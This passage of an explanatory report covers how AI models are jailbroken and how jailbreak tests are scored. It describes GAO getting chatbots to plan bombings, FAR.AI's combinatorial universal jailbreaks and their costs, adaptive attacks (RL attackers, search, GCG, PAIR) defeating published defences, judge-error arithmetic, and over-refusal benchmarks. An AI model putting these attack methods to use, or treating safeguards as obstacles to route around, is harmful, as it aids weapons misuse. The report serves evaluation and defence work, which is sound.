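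The four tests together provide somewhat more evidence. If investigators like these succeeded less than about 47% of the time, averaged over the four platforms, they would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all four tests. This calculation treats the tests as independent, although the investigators may well have learned from one platform how to approach the next. Even so, their success was probably not just luck.

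The tests can't show which platform is safer. All four failed, and each faced only one of the two scenarios, so even a reader who knew the companies' names couldn't tell a weak platform from an easy scenario. Random assignment kept GAO from choosing which company got the easier scenario, but two platforms per group were too few to even out the differences between platforms.

#### The companies' replies

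All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. They also disputed parts of the report, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which drew on reporting by MS NOW. Their best objection is that GAO had no control group of people attempting the same task with a search engine, so its tests could not measure how much the chatbots added.

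GAO accepts that the information wasn't new but says the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours, rather than weeks or months. That may well be right, but GAO didn't time anyone working without a chatbot, so the comparison is a judgement and the tests don't show how much uplift the platforms gave. The tests still show that a customer got help the developers had meant to withhold, since the platforms at first refused to give it.

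SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that GAO had used a paid US account, a type the company considers lower risk and moderates differently. This is a weak defence because an attacker can also buy a subscription.

Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policy. That is less than 1%, but an attacker may need only a few bad answers, and can also assemble a plan from answers that each look acceptable. A company that counts responses can therefore judge a set of conversations nearly perfect even when an auditor who reads the finished plan would be alarmed.

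The choice of topics probably mattered as well. Developers have put much of their effort into biological and chemical weapons, and the UK institute's figures show how much weaker a model can be on other topics. GAO's tests covered conventional explosives and attacks on the grid. Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, plans to hold hearings on AI, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. The senators would learn more from a rerun of the same tests on the current products than from further promises.

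### Pressure on the people inside

GAO could publish an embarrassing result because it didn't work for the companies. Staff testers do, and Ren and colleagues give the most detailed account of how that can affect their work. Their sample was small. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, only two were women, and all worked in China, many of them at ordinary tech companies or universities. The interviews show how a test can go wrong without anyone falsifying a result, but not how common these problems are or whether the leading American developers have them.

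Red-teaming often starts so late that a serious finding would cause a delay. Eleven of the interviewees said that it began after the software had been built, and four said that it sometimes came just before release. One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test his boss was already hinting that the testers should let the defenders (the blue team) win.

Another contractor's team, testing weather-forecasting software, found a way to pause the sensors that fed the AI. The team also made the system produce false disaster reports, which managers at first found entertaining enough to use as publicity. When the managers realized that the defenders could not fix the underlying flaw, they ordered the team to stop the attacks. If the team had then written up only the remaining tests, readers could not have known what was missing.

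Companies can also deliberately aim for weak compliance. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that its goal was to be the second-least compliant on AI safety, because regulators would target whoever came last. Testers also often lack the standing to object. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

The work can be distressing. Testers spend hours reading violent or sexual material and sometimes label it so that developers can train filters. Most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said that staff were responsible for their own mental health. At one company, men who found it disturbing to review AI-generated pornography moved to other work or resigned, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Besides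 harming testers, this is a poor way to staff a test, because the team loses what departing members have learned about the model.

Better tools might spare people some of this. Eleven testers told Ren and colleagues that they had high hopes for automated red-teaming but didn't rely on the available tools, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The interviews were published in 2025, and automated attackers have improved a lot since.

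### Outsiders with something to report

Independent researchers don't have a manager who wants the blue team to win, but they face other risks. Trying to obtain harmful output usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Many software companies offer security researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to punish them for good-faith testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes.

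Both authors have a stake in this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has tried to report jailbreaks. In October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

As of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic were found to offer outsiders a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Researchers must be accepted, then sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their submissions by criteria they can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them.

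Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is much more open, but it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish it after settling the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the channel because of outside pressure, after the government reportedly suspended access to the model, rather than because cyber risks are worse than biological ones.

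Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google argues that a disclosure programme is unsuitable because such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it points users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method rather than a single bad answer. They also dispute Google's premise, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

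A working jailbreak for weapons questions is dangerous until every company whose models it affects has fixed it, which is a good reason to keep it secret until then. A permanent ban on discussing it is stricter than necessary. It can also stop a researcher from warning the other affected companies, and some researchers avoid the bounties and post their findings on social media instead.

Conventional computer security dealt with a similar conflict by setting time limits. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of software flaws, alerted the affected companies and published the details once there is a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an equivalent for jailbreaks that would also grade their severity by a public standard. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released a first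 attempt, FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's existing process. Developers don't have to respond to these reports.

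## Testing by machine

Automated red-teaming uses software to do some or all of a tester's work. The simplest programs send a saved list of prompts to a model and count the refusals. More complex ones write their own attacks and revise them based on the model's answers. Both produce an attack success rate, but a model that refuses nearly every saved prompt can do very badly against a program that adapts.

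### The parts of an automated attack

An adaptive program starts with a list of goals, the forbidden things it will try to obtain. For each goal, an attacker, usually a language model, writes a prompt and sends it to the target. A judge decides whether the answer achieves the goal. If it doesn't, a rule determines the next step. The program might rewrite the prompt, return to an earlier one that came closer, or move on to the next goal.

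Even the list of dangerous requests to test can be hard to produce, because well-guarded models refuse to help write it. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI study, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) needed 360 such requests. They used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft many of them, and open-weight models to rate the more technical ones because proprietary models frequently refused.

Choosing what to try next involves working out why the last attack failed and writing a better one. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) tested which model should do each. The targets were AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) working in simulated telecom, coding and office systems. The judge checked whether the malicious action had happened in the simulation.

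When separate sessions of the model diagnosed the target's failures and wrote the next attack, 57.3% of attacks succeeded. The rate rose to 63.2% when the target diagnosed its own failures and a separate attacker wrote the next attempt. The target's session still held the reasoning and tool results behind its decision, which an outside critic saw only in part. When the target also had to write the next attack on itself, the rate fell to 46.2%. It often refused, and some of the attacks it did write were weak. Two testers could therefore use the same goals, target and attacker model and still report rates 17 points apart because they had assigned these jobs differently.

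Many tools have no such loop. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming tools, 18 of which could run tests on a model directly, and found that most of these 18 sent preset prompts through a fixed sequence of steps. Some, such as NVIDIA's Garak, come with their own prompts, which makes them convenient but hard to adapt. Others, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, provide a framework and leave testers to supply the data and code. More than half of the tools used an AI judge, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the judge's scores were.

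### Four classes of attack

**Fixed prompt sets** are cheap, and two developers can run the same set and compare results. But they soon become less useful because developers can train on published prompts, and a model that has learned to recognise those prompts may still fail against a new attack that uses the same idea.

**Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning** improve by trial and error. Perez and colleagues had one language model write test cases for another in 2022, and reinforcement learning now lets such an attacker adjust to the particular model it faces. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used a common version of the method. The attacker writes 16 prompts for one goal, and each earns a reward *r* of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then scores each prompt against its group:

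score = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success then scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the successful ones. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal, so this kind of attacker may learn little from a well-defended target.

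**Search methods** leave the attacker model unchanged and improve the prompts instead. A genetic algorithm, for example, keeps the most promising prompts, has a language model alter them, scores the new versions and repeats. Many searches need only the target's answers, so an outsider can run them on a commercial product. Searches work better with more detailed feedback, such as a filter's confidence score, because the program can then tell which failed prompts came close to working.

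**Methods that use the target's internals**, such as gradient-based attacks, usually need the model's weights and a lot of computation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GCG, which takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to write a prompt ending of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues consider current methods of this kind unreliable, since a prompt can't change by less than a token and one changed word can shift the answer unpredictably. They generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text.

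### Why attackers fall back on a few tricks

Suppose an attacker model can use two tricks, one that works 90% of the time and another that works 80%. It succeeds in 85% of its attempts if it uses them equally, and in 90% if it uses only the stronger one. Training that rewards only success therefore pushes it towards a single trick, which researchers call mode collapse, although a developer would want to know about both.

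Tava measured the effect in three training runs that pitted an attacker against a small Microsoft model as the model learned to refuse the attacks. At intervals, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 test goals, and software measured how different the eight were in meaning. By the end of training, this diversity had fallen by 37% to 39%. Meanwhile, the share of goals that the attacker achieved on its first attempt against the original version of the Microsoft model rose from 0–4% to 58–85%.

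The attacker had also come to favour requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical, which made up 14% of its successes early in training and 63% at the end. Its success rate improved steadily, so a tester who looked only at that figure would have missed the shift.

Some of the measured loss may reflect longer prompts, which tended to score as more alike from the start. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%. The narrowing also varied between runs. In one run, 79% of the final successes used the fictional or hypothetical framing, while in another 32% did and three other approaches remained common. Tava stopped the training early, partly for budget reasons and after seeing that diversity had dropped, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

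One remedy is a diversity reward, which gives the attacker a bonus for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. In the example above, a bonus of 0.2 for the neglected trick would raise its value from 0.8 to 1.0, above the favourite's 0.9. As the attacker repeated that trick, the bonus would shrink and other tricks would become worth trying. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several versions of this idea, including curiosity-driven red-teaming, which rewards novelty, and a method by Beutel and colleagues that rewards attacks for differing from past ones.

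*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes a different solution, which is to train the attacker to use each prompt in proportion to its reward. An attacker with only the two tricks above would then use the better one about 53% of the time.

In experiments for *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity reward sometimes produced an attacker that was both more successful and more varied. It also made training less stable, and some runs ended with very poor attackers. Even an attacker from a stable run may earn the reward by rewording the same trick, depending on how the software measures difference. Testers should therefore read a sample of the attacks before they rely on the total.

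### FAR.AI's leaderboard study

The July 2026 study by Timm and colleagues got its variety from a parts list. The researchers collected 67 building blocks, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request
- 21 additions, such as a false claim of authority
- 17 transformations, such as encoding the text or turning it into an image
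- 6 scripted follow-up messages

These parts can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

They tried the combinations on requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running all 1,500 on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. They first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain, and those that succeeded on at least 4 in a domain were tested on another 24. Combinations that succeeded on at least half of those were then tested on all 72 requests in that domain. A combination that reached a success rate of 75% in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

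| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert relied on a small set of building blocks that tend to work. But the random combinations did best in largely the same domains as the expert's, so a low-effort random search was a good way to find where these two models were weak. The true counts are probably higher, since the automated judge missed more successes than it wrongly counted.

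The results also varied by domain, and a jailbreak had to work in only one domain to count as universal. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. The expert found 10 in that domain on the older Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 did no better than its predecessor in the other domains. FAR.AI therefore overstates the results in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), when it says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked across every domain.

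The dollar figures may also understate an attacker's costs. The $58 is the cost of testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found, and it assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Many of the jailbreaks may also be near-duplicates, so finding a first one could take longer than the average suggests. The announcement gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5's cyber domain, but a second estimate in the technical report, which allows for near-duplicates and for checking that a jailbreak is reliable, is $206. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break by either method, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the second cheapest. For the other two models, FAR.AI estimates that finding a jailbreak with a search like its own would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

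### What fixed attacks miss

Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks. They fixed all 1,500 combinations in advance, including the follow-up messages, which stayed the same whatever the model answered. Searching for attacks against each live model would have been too expensive at this scale, and they aimed to define a minimum standard.

Leaving out adaptive attacks matters mainly for the verdict on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed, since Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed anyway. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. This means the study left out the attacks most likely to break the two models that passed. The universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, and GAO's investigators succeeded only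 after they began adapting their prompts.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a study of 121 models, shows how large the gap can be. Two of its jailbreak tests use fixed sets of attacks, one of manipulative prompts and the other of requests in code or cipher. A third uses PAIR, a 2023 method in which an attacker model keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the target's replies. The scores below are the percentage of attacks that each model resisted.

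| Model | Manipulative prompts | Encoded requests | Adaptive attack (PAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 96.8 | 99.7 | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |

The main tables in *aiXamine* label the first four models Gemini 3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude-4.5, but the researchers tested small or fast versions, in November and December 2025. The scores are weak evidence about those companies' flagship models, then or now, but they show how misleading a fixed test can be. Someone who saw only the first two columns would think all five models were about equally safe. Averaging the columns isn't much better, since it gives Gemini 3 a jailbreak score of about 70 and hides its score of 20.

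Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Qwen3.5 models are exceptions. All five sizes of Qwen3.5 in the detailed results scored between 97 and 99 against PAIR, so a model doesn't have to be large or proprietary to resist it. But Qwen's resistance may have made it worse at handling harmless requests. On one set of harmless requests that look suspicious, Qwen3.5-27B responded appropriately to only 43%, compared with 81% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 91% for Gemini 3 Flash.

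### Published defences under adaptive attack

A high score against PAIR shows that a model resists PAIR, but it is weaker evidence that the model would resist an attacker who has studied its particular defences. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences as such an attacker would. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the class of attack it thought most likely to work and ran it with plenty of computing power. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

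The 12 defences covered four approaches:

- **Extra instructions:** Some defences remind the model what the user really asked for. Two of these stopped nearly all of a benchmark's fixed attacks, with success rates as low as 1%, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- **Training on known attacks:** One model that had reported a 2% success rate on fixed attacks failed 96% of the time.
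- **Filters:** Search beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.
- **Hidden checks:** Some defences rely on a test that the attacker doesn't know about. Search beat one of these 76% of the time without any knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

People still did better than automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke every case in a selected set, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the people, because only one of the hundreds of participants had to succeed on each case. Even so, a developer who relied on the search alone would have missed weaknesses that people could find.

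These results undermine the usual evidence for a new defence, which is a near-zero success rate for old attacks. That figure is close to worthless if nobody has designed an attack for the defence in question. The results don't mean that every safeguard on a current product would fail in the same way. Most of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, rather than jailbreaks by the user. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence by itself and didn't try to measure how much effort a break required. They still see some value in filters, which are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

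### Old attacks on new models

Fixed prompts are still the right tool for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests whenever software changes to make sure that past faults haven't returned. A developer can test each new model with every jailbreak that worked on an earlier one.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI through DeepSeek's own online service. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. But a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged in 100% of cases and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time.

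Timm and colleagues had adapted public jailbreaks for their study because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording. They would not have needed to do this for V4-Pro. A regression test with a single saved prompt would have exposed the problem before release.

If a model refuses a known jailbreak in its original wording, that alone is weak evidence that it will refuse other versions. Timm and colleagues advise developers to turn each jailbreak they discover into a reusable template, so that later tests can include new versions of it. Testing before release matters most for models like V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek can add filters to its own service, but it can't fix the copies that other people already have.

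## Deciding whether an attack succeeded and counting successes

Large tests produce far more answers than people can read, so testers routinely use automated judges. A judge's mistakes can change a model's score more than a real improvement in the model would.

### Keywords, people and models as judges

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which searches each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that" and counts every answer without one as a success. It takes almost no compute, but it detects only the phrases that refusals usually begin with. If a model gives a page of vague or invented instructions without apologizing, the rule counts a successful jailbreak even though the instructions are useless. The rule also misses harm that follows an apology. For example, a model might decline to write a piece of malware and then describe its design in enough detail for a programmer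 to build it.

Alexandra Souly and colleagues addressed empty answers in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of 313 forbidden requests. A language model judges each answer and gives refusals a score of zero. It rates other answers from 1 to 5 for how specific and convincing they are, then converts the average to a scale from 0 to 1. Several jailbreaks with high published success rates scored poorly, partly because the tricks that got past refusals also made the models less competent. An answer that refuses and then leaks help still scores zero if the judge classes it as a refusal.

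Specialists can tell whether instructions would work, as the bomb squad commander did for GAO. But they are slow and expensive, and without written rules they may judge the same answer differently. Chouldechova and colleagues add that nobody can measure a judge's accuracy until someone has defined what the judge should detect. Contested harms such as stereotyping are the hardest to define.

To use a model judge, testers give a language model the request, the answer and a set of rules, and it returns a verdict in seconds. It can recognise an empty answer or a refusal that still gives away harmful information, but it also makes mistakes. In one study, the judge marked answers as harmful when they contained only an end-of-text marker.

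The choice of judge can change which model appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet, so Sonnet appeared safer.

Testers also have to choose which mistakes they would rather make. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) compared five candidate judges for an MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, using 921 items for which they already had the right verdicts. One candidate wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless answers but missed 84.8% of harmful ones, while another missed 11.4% and wrongly flagged 75.9%. The team chose a judge that missed 17.1% and wrongly flagged 29.7%, but concedes that this isn't accurate enough for a finished benchmark.

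### When false alarms outnumber successes

False positives distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 attacks and 50 of them succeed, a true rate of 0.5%. The judge catches all 50 but has a false-positive rate of 2%, so it also counts 199 of the 9,950 failed attacks as successes. The tester then reports 249 successes, a rate of about 2.5%, which is five times the true rate. About four in five of the reported successes are false.

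False alarms also hide progress. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.25%, the reported rate would fall only from about 2.5% to 2.2%, and even a model that never failed would have a reported rate of 2%.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula for a test with one try per goal:

expected success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the false-positive rate. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards:

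α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (2.49 − 2) / (100 − 2), or 0.5%. But when successes are rare, a small error in the estimated false-positive rate can greatly change the result. If the tester estimated that rate at 1.5% instead of 2%, the corrected figure would be 1%, twice the true success rate.

For rare harms, it is usually better to have people check every answer the judge flags. In the example, they would read 249 answers instead of 10,000. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find successes the judge missed. To find those, people would have to sample the answers it did not flag, and they may need to read hundreds to find one success.

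The same formula shows why using one judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both of two models, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. Yet it reports a success rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first model, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second.

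Something similar has happened with real models. Two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe answers for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The attack method can also cause judging errors. Strings of nonsense characters may make a model ramble, and some common judges count rambling as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack method.

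### What a success rate estimates

Even if a judge labels every response correctly, those labels don't establish what the attack success rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the rate like a poll that estimates how a country would vote. In their account, it estimates the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model, which they define mathematically.

Their threat model has three parts. The success criterion, *s*, defines which answers count as undesirable for a given request. The goal distribution, *D*, sets out which harmful requests the tester cares about and how much weight each kind has. The conditions, *C*, cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether the attacker developed the attack on the target or on a different model.

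A tester can't apply *s* directly or try every request in *D*, so the judge stands in for *s* and a finite list of prompts stands in for *D*. If either substitute is poor, the tester can compute the percentage correctly and still learn little about the model's safety.

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that are together sufficient for two success rates to support a claim that one model is safer or that one attack is better. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the quantities behind the two rates must be worth comparing. They illustrate it with a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one, a comparison that would be unfair however many patients took part.

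The other condition is measurement validity, which means each rate must measure what it is supposed to measure. Running more attacks narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct a biased judge or a badly chosen list of prompts.

Poorly chosen prompts can make attack success rates misleading. For a 2024 comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote a well-known list of 160 supposedly harmful requests based on the usage policies of large AI companies. The models answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. But the adult-content requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would hardly break any company's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts on political activity against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. The high success rates for political activity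 are therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4 kept to its developer's rules.

### One try or the best of many

In most jailbreak studies, the "attack success rate" is the share of *goals* that the attacker achieved rather than, as the name suggests, the share of attacks that worked. Studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal, which matters because a model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time.

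If a prompt succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. The table applies this formula to two imaginary models, assuming a perfect judge.

| Model | One try per goal | Best of 50 tries | Best of 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a 1% chance of failing on every goal | 1% | 39% | 98% |
| B: always fails on one goal in 100, never on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

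Models A and B look equally safe when each goal is tried once. But an attacker who keeps trying can make A fail on nearly every goal, while B has a single weakness that its developer could fix. Attack success rates of 1% and 39% could even come from the same model, tested under different rules.

Published comparisons have mixed these rules. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of goals against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG, a gradient-based attack. They generated 392 answers per goal with their own method and kept the most promising one, but generated only one answer per goal with GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude only that these two figures can't show which method is better.

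They then reran part of the experiment, drawing 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. The chance of success on a single try stayed near 20% under nearly all the settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the answers more random. Although the extra randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts, it gave others a small chance where they had almost none before, and a small chance is usually enough to produce at least one success over enough tries.

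Repeating a plain prompt can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts from Chu's study unaltered to a small Llama 2 model, sampled 50 answers to each with high randomness, and counted at least one success on 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu's study had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the prompts were mild, so the gap means little. Still, anyone who reports a best-of-many rate for a new jailbreak should show that it beats repeating the unaltered prompt.

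Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. With a false-positive rate of 2%, a judge that reads 50 answers per goal would wrongly record a success on about 64% of goals, even if the model refused every time. This figure assumes that the errors are independent, but a judge may repeat the same verdict, right or wrong, on similar answers. Even so, a judge accurate enough for one try per goal may be too inaccurate for fifty.

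A single-try rate measures how often an attack works for someone who asks once, while a best-of-many rate is closer to what a determined attacker gets. Either is legitimate if the report states the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions were often ambiguous and that researchers often left the calculation out of the code they released. If testers save every answer and verdict, others can recount the results by a different rule.

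### Refusals of harmless requests

A low success rate may only mean that the model refuses too much, so testers also need harmless requests, ideally ones that closely resemble harmful ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program is harmless, but a crude filter might block it because of the word "kill". The lab lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

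On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index gives more weight to the refusals because the harms are so serious. Both kinds of request cover the same types of harm. The index draws on five sets of tests, four of them public and one that the company wrote to check whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques.

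How much more weight can decide which model comes out ahead. Take two imaginary models, a cautious one that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, and a helpful one that refuses 85% and answers 95%. In a simple weighted average, the scores would be:

| Weight on refusals | Cautious model | Helpful model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to answers | 79.5 | 90 |
| Twice as much | 86 | 88.3 |
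| Four times as much | 91.2 | 87 |

Both models are the same in each row. A bank choosing a customer-service chatbot and a school choosing a homework helper may want different weights, so they should look at the two underlying rates before the combined score.

The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, in areas such as offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. It plans to add other topics later, including non-consensual sexual images and malicious use of tools. These exclusions make the verdicts easier to defend, but they remove many of the requests on which a model is most likely to be too strict or too lenient.

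Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without filters. This matches what a motivated attacker could do with each. The comparison is less useful to a company that plans to add its own filters to an open-weight model, because the published score would understate the finished product's protection.

### Scoring the request and the answer separately

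Sorting requests into harmful and harmless works badly in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes an alternative method used by Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments. Scale AI's graders give each conversation two scores.

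The graders score the request first, without looking at the answer. Otherwise the same request would look more innocent after a harmless answer than after a dangerous one. A cover story, such as a claim to be a professional security tester, doesn't make the request count as less malicious. The graders then score the answer by what the user would still have to do to carry out the attack. A user given a general explanation still has to write the code and find a target, whereas a user given working code only has to find a target.

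The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. The same working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders also judge the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers count as a tool if the user can combine them into one. Judging the whole conversation addresses the problem in OpenAI's reply to GAO, which counted responses one at a time.

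In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written cyber-misuse prompts. A model judge counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The highest violation rate was 44%, for an open-weight model. Every proprietary frontier model was below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

A rate below 1% means the judge flagged at most 18 of a model's 1,849 answers, few enough for an expert to check by hand. False alarms can't have been common on those two models, because each one would have counted towards the rate, but the judge could still have missed real violations. The test was also easier than the method Scale recommends, since each prompt was a single message. Oathout and colleagues advise testers to attack the model while it works as a coding agent, writing and running programs, and to have cyber experts decide whether the result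 is dangerous.

Their rules also count over-refusal as a failure. Scale writes four versions of each topic, from harmless to dangerous, and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Refusing to explain a port scanner, a standard tool for finding open connections on a network, protects nobody when an open-weight model will explain it.

### Current break rates and what counts as an attempt

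Gray Swan publishes some of the most recent misuse results. Its tests for chemical and biological weapons each cover 54 models and include both single messages and longer conversations. These were the rates for three models from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

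Each figure is the chance that an attack succeeds "within one attempt". In Gray Swan's public contests, an attempt is one user message, and 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. In the misuse tests, an attempt may well be a whole conversation, because some of the attacks take several turns. The contest rates and the test rates therefore shouldn't go in the same ranking.

The three models' rates can be compared if the judge makes similar errors on all of them, but they don't show how well each model would withstand repeated attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% could come from a small chance of failure on every request, as with imaginary model A, or from a few requests on which it nearly always fails, as with model B. A developer would need the results for each goal to know which problem to fix.

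### The resilience gap

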